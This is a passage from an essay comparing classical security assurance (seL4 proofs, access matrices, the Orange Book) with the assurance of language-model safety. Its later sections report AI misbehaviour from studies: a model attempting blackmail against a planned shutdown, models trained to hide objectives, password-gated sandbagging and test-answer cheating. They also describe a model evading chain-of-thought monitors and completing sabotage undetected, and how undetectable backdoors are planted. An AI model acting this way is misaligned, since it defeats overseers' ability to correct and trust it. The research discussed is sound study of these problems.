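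κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

Perfect agreement would be 1. Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations of the text, not from carelessness. In one, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model wrote one, and o3 passed the curriculum because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. Three programs that read Joe's cell in the matrix would all get the same answer.

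The figures show that the Model Spec doesn't settle many requests that a user might plausibly send. They don't measure how often such problems arise in ordinary conversations, because the requests were designed to cause trouble. Chan worries that publishing adherence figures could make the problem worse, since a developer under pressure to score well could make a demanding rule vaguer or leave it out.

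### Turning words into a formal policy

A developer might respond by translating the English text into a formal policy that a computer can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a test for such a translation, called mutual entailment. Let *N* be the natural-language text and *P* the formal policy. They pass if, in every state that the system can reach,

*N* permits a request ⇔ *P* permits it.

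The test has to hold in both directions. The model can do harm that the text was meant to prevent if *P* permits something that *N* forbids, and it cannot do its job if *P* forbids something that *N* permits.

Christodorescu and colleagues consider a programmer who tells an AI agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a website where programmers keep code and discuss problems with it.) They translate this into a policy that lets the agent open issue 745, write in its comment box and touch nothing else. This policy seems right, but it is too strict if the programmer also expected the agent to close the issue, and we can't tell from the instruction alone whether they did.

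Checking whether *P* and *N* entail each other is therefore uncertain even when *P* is perfectly clear. A program can work out what *P* permits in any given state, but working out what *N* permits requires interpreting an ambiguous sentence, and any automatic procedure will do that correctly only with some probability. More computing power would not remove this uncertainty, because the sentence may have no single correct reading.

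*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests weakening the test in ways that might make it usable. Developers could fix the meaning of some terms in advance, such as by listing the websites that count as trusted. They could restrict how people phrase instructions and which policies the system accepts, to make the check more reliable. They could also look for translation methods with a known limit on how far *P* can differ from *N*. All of these are open research problems.

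Translation is still worth attempting because it moves the guesswork earlier. Someone can read *P* before it takes effect, and a conventional mechanism then applies it the same way every time. A language model that judges each request directly has to guess every time. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time lets an attacker through the other 1%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once.

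The advantage shrinks if the agent needs a new policy for every task. Suppose the programmer next asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent has already read comments that strangers left on that page, and those comments could mislead the program that writes the next policy.

### Formal policies have surprised people too

An access matrix shows definitely who has which rights now, but it may not show who could gain them later. Saltzer and Schroeder raised this difficulty when they asked whether O'Hara could get at file X in any way. Harrison and colleagues took up the same question a year later. They called a system safe if an unreliable subject cannot pass a right to someone who did not already have it.

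Sam and Joe's system has seven commands. One creates a file and makes its creator the owner, three let an owner give someone the right to read, write or execute a file, and three take those rights away. No command transfers ownership, so Joe can obtain the right to write to Data only if Sam grants it. Anyone can verify this by reading the commands.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every protection system. Commands may create new subjects and objects, so the matrix can grow without limit and a search through its future states may never end. They proved the result by using the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Answering the safety question is then as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will eventually do, which no algorithm can do in every case.

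They noted that this does not stop anyone from proving a particular system safe, just as people have proved the grammars of particular programming languages unambiguous without a general test for ambiguity. They found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the matrix, though they admitted that such systems are unrealistic. Even Sam and Joe's system falls outside this class, because creating a file takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, one of them in a proof about this restricted class, but the general result stands. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes another system from 1976 whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

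A policy can also be precise and wrong. The most widely accepted formal definition of security in the 1980s came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who were modeling military secrecy. It gives each subject a clearance and each object a classification. A state of the system is secure if no subject is reading above its clearance or reading at one level while writing at a lower one, and the access matrix permits every access in progress. A system is secure if every state it passes through is secure.

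McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, described a System Z that meets this definition. It has only one kind of action. When any subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the request. If a clerk with no clearance asks for the war plans, System Z declassifies everything, including the plans, and gives him access. The new state meets the definition of secure because nobody is reading above his clearance, even though anyone can now get access to any object by asking.

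Some people responded to System Z with "Who cares?" Others said that the definition tacitly forbade changing an object's classification while it was in use. McLean replied that Bell and LaPadula had stated no such condition, that one of their own example rules broke it, and that a system without such changes would be too rigid to use. He proposed setting conditions on the actions that lead from one state to the next as well as on the states.

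System Z resembles the CPR case in that a system could follow the written rule while defeating its purpose. But McLean found the fault and proposed a repair from the text of the definition alone, without anyone having to build or run System Z. When a rule exists only as a pattern in a model's weights, there is no text to read, so people have to find the mistakes one at a time in the model's answers.

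### Vague standards and their interpreters

A different objection comes from law. Courts apply vague standards every day, and a judge can decide whether a driver took "reasonable care" without a definition fixed in advance. If law can work with such terms, it seems unfair to demand that a developer list the correct output for every input.

The comparison shows that vagueness alone does not disqualify a policy, but a vague legal standard is applied by a judge, who has the authority to settle the case, gives reasons that a higher court can review, and leaves a decision that narrows the standard for the next case. This fits the corrected first assumption, which allows a policy to leave a decision to someone's judgment if it specifies when and whose. The notes that OpenAI's staff checked for its 596 test conversations work a little like precedents. When nobody has ruled on a conversation, the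 model applies the standard itself, but its answer does not settle the case because OpenAI may later call it a violation. A court also usually rules after the event, with time to hear both sides, whereas a protection mechanism has to decide before it opens the file.

The strict version of the first assumption, that the policy is complete and known to be right, therefore fails for the systems of 1975 as well as for language models. A weaker version still holds: something other than the system's own behavior must determine whether an action was permitted. Published specifications meet this requirement for some requests. For example, when GPT-4o became sycophantic, people could say that it had departed from the Model Spec. The claim that trained safety behavior has no stated policy is too strong for models with a published specification, but it remains true for requests on which careful readers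 of that specification disagree.

The mechanism checks Sam's table when Joe tries to read Data, so if Sam removes Joe's right to read it, Joe's next attempt fails. A model does not check the Model Spec in this way, even where the document is clear. If OpenAI rewrites a clause, a model it has already trained behaves as before until someone retrains it or puts the new wording into its instructions, and then someone has to test whether the change worked.

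## Proving that an implementation matches its specification

The builders of the most secure conventional systems state mathematically what the system must do and then prove that the program does it, rather than relying on tests alone.

The proof links four descriptions of the same system. The policy defines in ordinary language who may do what. A formal model expresses the policy mathematically, as Bell and LaPadula did for military secrecy. The specification describes each operation the system offers and its effects, and the code implements them. Assurance requires justifying every step from one description to the next. Anderson blamed the lack of formal models for much of the insecurity of systems in 1972. Without a model, designers had no way to turn security requirements into technical specifications, and evaluators had no criteria for accepting the finished product.

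### The Orange Book's highest class

The US military later made these steps into a standard. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, grades computer systems by how far a buyer can trust their security. It repeats Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor almost word for word. Its highest class is A1, "verified design".

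An A1 system has the same security features as a system in the class below, B3. It earns the higher grade through better evidence that those features work. Its developer has to:

- write a formal model of the access policy, and prove that the model is consistent with its own axioms and sufficient to support the policy;
- write a formal specification of what the trusted computing base does;
- show that the specification agrees with the model, by proof where suitable tools exist;
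- show by informal argument that the hardware and software agree with the specification;
- search with formal methods for hidden leaks of the kind Lampson described.

Even at class A1, the proofs cover only the specification. The Orange Book put proofs about source code "beyond class A1" because they had turned out to be so difficult. The first requirement, a formal model of the security policy, is also harder to meet than it looks because a consistent model can still be the wrong one, as McLean showed with System Z.

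### The seL4 proof

Twenty-six years later, in *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that extended to the code. seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges. It does the job of the supervisor in Saltzer and Schroeder's example and leaves almost everything else, including the software that operates devices, to ordinary programs.

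Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's code refines its specification, meaning that the code never does anything the specification does not allow. Let *s* be a state of the running code and σ a state of the specification, and let *R*(σ, *s*) mean that the two correspond. The proof has to show that

if *R*(σ, *s*) and the code can move from *s* to *s*′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ with *R*(σ′, *s*′).

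Suppose the specification says that when one program's turn ends, the kernel may run any other program that is ready. The code might always take the first program in a queue of ready programs. This is narrower than the specification permits, but each move the code makes still has a counterpart in the specification. If the code could ever pick a suspended program, that move would have no counterpart and the proof would fail. If every move has a counterpart, the specification allows anything the code can do from a matching starting state.

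The proof does not restrict what user programs do with their own memory, so it covers well-behaved, faulty and malicious programs. A kernel like this could therefore serve as the trusted mechanism that confinement requires.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is itself 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 were spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

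Before the team began checking the C code in earnest, students who had used the kernel in several projects and other developers who had begun adapting it to a second type of processor found 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. The project later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say they had proved only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is easier to examine, because it uses simpler concepts and is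 a third of the length of the code when both are in the same notation. They had also proved that a formal model of seL4's access control was secure, but had not yet connected that proof to the one about the code. The seL4 project still warns that the proofs may not cover everything users expect of the kernel.

Any change to the kernel can also require new proof. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke properties that other parts of the proof relied on.

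### The missing specification

The same method could prove that the software running a language model multiplies and adds exactly as the weights specify. The weights would then be the specification, so the model could never violate it. But that specification would consist of billions of numbers, not a shorter or simpler description that people can examine.

A useful proof has to compare the network with a requirement that someone wrote independently of it. For some requirements this is possible. Take a network with two inputs and one output,

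*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. At the input (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose the requirement is that *y* stays positive when either input changes by up to 0.1. Trying examples can't settle this because there are infinitely many inputs in that range, but a short calculation can:

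- *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6;
- *x*₁ + *x*₂ therefore lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.7;
- both are positive, so ReLU changes neither;
- *y* is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

This proves that *y* is positive for every input in the range. The method is called interval bound propagation because it carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one step at a time.

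If the inputs may change by up to 0.3, the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the difference between −0.1 and 1.1, which ReLU turns into 0 to 1.1. The lower bound on *y* is now 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the proof fails, even though *y* never falls below 0.4 in this range. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest sum, which needs *x*₁ = 0.7, with the largest difference, which needs *x*₁ = 1.3, and *x*₁ cannot take both values at once.

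Splitting the problem into two cases fixes the proof. When *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the formula simplifies to *y* = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.4. When *x*₁ is smaller, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.9. Verification tools split problems automatically, but each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one, so the tools depend on good bounds to rule out most of them early.

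### Why "harmless" has no such formula

The requirement in the example has two parts, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. Anyone can tell whether an input is in the set and whether *y* is positive. A proof that a language model is harmless would also need both parts.

The set of inputs would have to include every way of asking for something dangerous, in any language and at any length. A small range around one example doesn't cover this set, because a request can keep its meaning while every word changes, or reverse its meaning when someone adds "not". Listing the requests is also hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 fragments.

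The condition on the output is harder still, because whether an answer is harmful depends on its context. A developer could train a second network to recognize harmful text and try to prove that the first never produces anything the second would flag. But even with that proof, the first network could still produce harmful text that the second fails to flag.

Some conditions on a model's output can be defined exactly, such as a rule that it must never contain a particular password. Enforcing such a rule usually doesn't require a proof about the weights. A short conventional program can search each answer for the password before anyone sees it, and that program is far easier to verify than the model.

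### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Researchers have compared neural-network verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. Within a time limit, the tool must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 3,618 tasks in 30 groups, up from 25 groups in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

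The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It splits cases as in the example above but uses tighter bounds than plain intervals. One group of tasks involves small networks that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Some of these tasks once took days, but three of the tools solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes per task.

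The 94% applies to tasks that researchers designed for these tools. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it classified images, and some of its tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. The networks closest in design to a language model were two vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture to classify images. To make verification feasible, their designers shrank them to about 70,000 parameters each, roughly a millionth the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters.

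Networks that are easier to verify can be less useful. One group used image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. The best-certified one labeled 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When every pixel could change by 2/255 of its full range, α,β-CROWN could guarantee the right label for 66.0% of the pictures. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

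The tasks closest to chatbot safety come from a set called safeNLP. In one part, a classifier with about 4,000 parameters has to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns the question into a list of numbers. The designers generated variants of each question with typos, changed words and different phrasing, and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. A verification tool then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. However, a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

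Verification tools can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They usually have no such check when a tool reports that it has proved a property, and requiring tools to supply proofs that another program can verify is still a long-term goal. Isabelle can already export its proofs in a form that a small, simple checker can verify independently.

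### What a clean test shows

Without a proof, developers rely on testing. In 1972 the military's usual test was a "tiger team" of experts who tried to break into a system. Anderson thought these exercises had little value as evidence of security. The result depends on the team's skill, and after the developer repairs the flaws it found, nobody knows how many are left. Anderson knew of no tiger team that had failed to break in, but he said that such a failure would still leave the system's security unknown.

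Statistics can support a somewhat stronger conclusion. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests and a developer tests it on *n* requests drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For a service that handles a million requests a day, this still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about 3 million tests without a failure.

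The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive in use and the developer recognizes every failure. Attackers don't choose requests at random. If one strange wording in a billion makes the model explain how to build a weapon, 3,000 ordinary requests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The rule also fails if the model can detect when it is being tested, because its answers in tests are then no guide to its answers in use.

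The seL4 proof covers every request that a program can make of the kernel, so it applies to whatever requests an attacker chooses. The attacker has to look instead for a false assumption in the proof, such as the assumption that the hardware works correctly. Testing can help to find such errors, and the Orange Book required it even for class A1. But testing is a poor substitute for proof when attackers choose the inputs.

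### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability should have to demonstrate safety with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. They note that critical infrastructure already has to meet strict safety standards and that AI systems may soon be just as critical. Their approach combines a mathematical description of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification.

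Some of the competition's tasks already follow this plan on a tiny scale. In one group, a neural network steers a simulated drone, and the tool has to prove that the drone's motion remains stable. Two tools solved all 80 tasks. But the drone's motion was modeled by another small neural network, trained to approximate the physics, so the proof covers a real drone only as far as it behaves like the approximation.

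Opponents of the proposal emphasize this difficulty most. Engineers can describe a drone's motion well enough to measure the description's error. To prove that a chatbot's medical advice never hurts anyone, they would have to define "hurt", describe the patient's body, and predict what the patient will do with the advice. Supporters can reply that every proof, including seL4's, rests on assumptions, and that stating them is better than not knowing them. This is a good argument when a system has a narrow task in a well-understood setting, but for a general-purpose model, the assumptions would include nearly everything that is in doubt.

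Progress since 2024 has mainly reduced the labor of verification. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck in two months by having the AI system Claude Code write it, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 tasks in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it. Language models can also write proofs, and nobody has to trust the model if an independent checker accepts the proof. If this cuts the work of a proof like seL4's from years to weeks, developers could verify much more of the conventional software around a model.

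Making proofs easier to produce does not supply the missing specification. A language model can draft the specification, but the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. A person still has to read the theorem and decide whether it matches what the developer intended.

### Safety cases

Many developers and researchers have therefore turned to the safety case, a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something reviewers can examine, such as a test result, a calculation or a proof. The argument's strength depends on the weakest claim the conclusion needs.

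In one version, the developer tries to show that a model cannot cause a certain harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which reconsiders the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, cites a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. A developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a serious attack because it fails at the simpler tasks that any such attack would require. The developer then does not have to define harmlessness or predict when the model will refuse, but still has to show that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed and that the tasks are necessary for an attack. The argument no longer holds once a new model can do the tasks.

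For a capable model, the developer needs a different argument, either that the model will not misuse its abilities or that something outside it will prevent the harm. Evidence that the model will refuse comes largely from tests, so the rule of three and its conditions apply. If the developer relies on an outside barrier, the evidence can include a proof about the barrier's code.

A safety case has some precedent in the older tradition, since Class A1 also accepted an informal argument for one step, showing that the code agreed with the specification. But Class A1 reviewers could compare the two texts directly. Reviewers of a trained model have the developer's written rules and a sample of the model's answers, and they have to judge from that sample how the model will behave on all other inputs.

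## What can be learned by inspecting a model

The developer of a trained model can let reviewers examine every weight as well as the model's answers. If a model has 70 billion weights, printing them at 500 to a page would fill 140 million pages, and nobody could tell from those pages what the model will refuse to do.

Length is only part of the difficulty. A line of the seL4 kernel describes an operation that a programmer can look up and trace to the other lines that depend on it. A weight is a number such as 0.0173 that affects many unrelated answers and means nothing apart from the other weights. Ben Pace observes in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that a neural network is in one sense already as transparent as it can be, since people can look at every part of it. But they do not understand what the parts do together.

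### What an inspection has to find

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted line-by-line inspection because unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use. In a language model, an unwanted path is a kind of input that rarely appears in ordinary conversations and gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a model might write sound code for everyone except the customers of one company. Testers would miss this unless they happened to mention that company.

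A useful inspection would find such paths. To provide assurance, it would also have to give reviewers grounds for saying that none are left. Someone who has read every line of the seL4 kernel knows that there are no more lines to read, though they may have misunderstood one.

### Features, circuits and the Jacobian lens

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work inside. They mostly examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing a particular text. The network processes the text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every fragment of the text.

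The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. A probe takes little compute, but it detects only the property researchers chose to look for, and it may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to inspect a model without deciding in advance what to look for. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People or other models then have to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers can also link features into an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one output. A graph might explain why the model refused a particular request,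 but researchers would have to make another graph for the next request.

Researchers at Anthropic added another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ they estimate how a small change in the activations *h* would affect the final layer, from which the model picks its words:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

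The average covers a thousand sample texts, every position *t* in them, and every position *t*′ from *t* onward. Multiplying a new list of activations by *J*ℓ and then converting the result into words, as the model's last step does, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output now or later.

In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. Before the user asks anything, "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" are near the top of the list. When the dose is a normal 1,000 mg, the list has "safe" and "safely" instead.

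In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Before the model had written a word, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the patterns for "fake" and similar words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13.

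This comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from inspection, because ordinary testing had shown no blackmail. The 13 attempts do not measure how often the model would attempt blackmail in actual use, since nobody uses the altered version. In most of the altered runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds.

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single text fragment, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and some lists from later layers also make no sense. Anthropic says that the patterns the lens reads are not involved in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. The researchers accept that a well-practiced harmful behavior might bypass those patterns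 too.

Tools that read activations are also limited because activations exist only while the model is processing text. A reviewer using such a tool has to supply an input that triggers the unwanted behavior, unless the behavior also leaves a trace when the model processes ordinary text. By contrast, a programmer can read source code to see what a program will do on February 29 without waiting for that date.

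### Auditing exercises

One way to measure what inspection can find is to plant a behavior in a model and ask people to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that the automatic graders used in training had biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal this. Four teams, not all with access to the model's internals, then tried to identify its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

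The Anthropic researchers later tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the user asked for 17 times 23, and neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. So this behavior did leave a trace on ordinary text, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have seen them among words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to guess that they mattered.

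Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger exercise with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and had been further trained not to admit to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was correct.

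The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings of documents, then had the audited model continue them outside the usual chat format, where it revealed more. Tools that read the model's internals helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

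Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better. But planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave readable traces.

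Every model in that exercise had something to find, so the agent could not raise a false alarm about a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as well. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid their real ability, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

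The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Deception probes had pointed to an underperformer on many of the tests, but the models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team could not tell which readings to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models cannot establish a detection rate.

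Training on a single example of a correct answer was enough to restore both underperformers to full performance. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

### The model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. People can read it without special tools, and developers use other models to search it for signs of misbehavior. In 2025, researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called such monitoring a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

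OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra supports the claim that secure-design principles presuppose inspectable mechanisms. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

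OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the flagging system relies partly on the chain of thought, however, the lower count could reflect better behavior, less revealing reasoning, or both. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

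Design changes could make the reasoning even harder to follow. Astra uses looped transformers, according to Fortune (2026). These networks pass activations through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

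Even a fully accurate chain of thought covers only requests that someone has made. It is more like the event log used in compromise recording than a line-by-line inspection, and it is a weak log because the monitored model writes it.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools might close many of these gaps, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's decision. It could then guarantee approval to applicants who pay for a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

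Their first construction works for any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. If part of an application contains a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the normal decision. As long as one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), an efficient algorithm that can only submit applications and see the decisions has no realistic chance of finding one that triggers the check. Someone who reads the classifier's code could still notice that it checks signatures, which is a good argument for inspection over testing.

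Another construction hides the backdoor even from a reviewer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks of the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

Here *x* is the application written as a list of numbers. The *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The company trains the model honestly but tampers with the source of the random numbers. The resulting *gᵢ* look random, yet adding the secret key to *x* shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Because cos(2π(*u* + ½)) = −cos(2π*u*), each term in the sum changes sign, which turns a refusal into an approval.

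The proof that nobody can detect this holds under the following conditions:

- The network has a single hidden layer of random features, which training does not change. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for the cosine network above and for a similar one built from ReLUs.
- For the cosine network, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case. For the ReLU network, it is hard on average to find a fully connected group planted in a large random graph.
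- The reviewer's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network.
- Whoever trains the network plants the backdoor deliberately and controls the random numbers.

Language models don't meet the first condition, because they have many layers and training adjusts the weights throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training of this kind. The theorem therefore does not show that anyone could hide an undetectable backdoor in GPT-6 Astra, and it does not cover accidental flaws. But it refutes the general claim that anyone with all of a network's weights, enough skill and a realistic amount of computing can find out whether the network is safe.

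A bank might still protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company used them. It could also add random noise to each application and average the decisions, so that small changes no longer matter. This second defense requires knowing roughly how large a change triggers the backdoor, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

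### Whether partial transparency adds up

Interpretability researchers hope that partial understanding will accumulate, and don't usually claim that their tools reveal everything. Pace quotes Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who argued that people build things that work as intended by understanding how the parts work and combining them deliberately. On this view, anything that improves understanding of AI systems also makes them more likely to behave as intended.

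A simple calculation supports Shah. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden behavior, and an inspection method finds it 60% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance that the model has the behavior falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%.

If three such methods miss things independently and all find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.7%. But if all three miss the same 40% of cases, the second and third inspections add nothing and the chance stays at 4.3%.

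Pace gives a reason to expect the less favorable case. In his example, prisoners do maintenance work around a prison and may be plotting to escape. The guards start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work there improves, but the prisoners dig their tunnel from block 18. Pace thinks greater transparency can similarly make an AI system more useful without making it more secure, if harmful reasoning moves to wherever people still can't follow it.

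*AuditBench* has some evidence for each side. With conversation alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it also had summaries from an automated testing tool called Petri, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The two approaches missed different things, and Shah's argument depends on such differences. Results for the hardest models to audit fit Pace's argument better. These models had learned their behavior from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The training against confessing had targeted only the models' responses, yet tools that examine their internals also failed to help.

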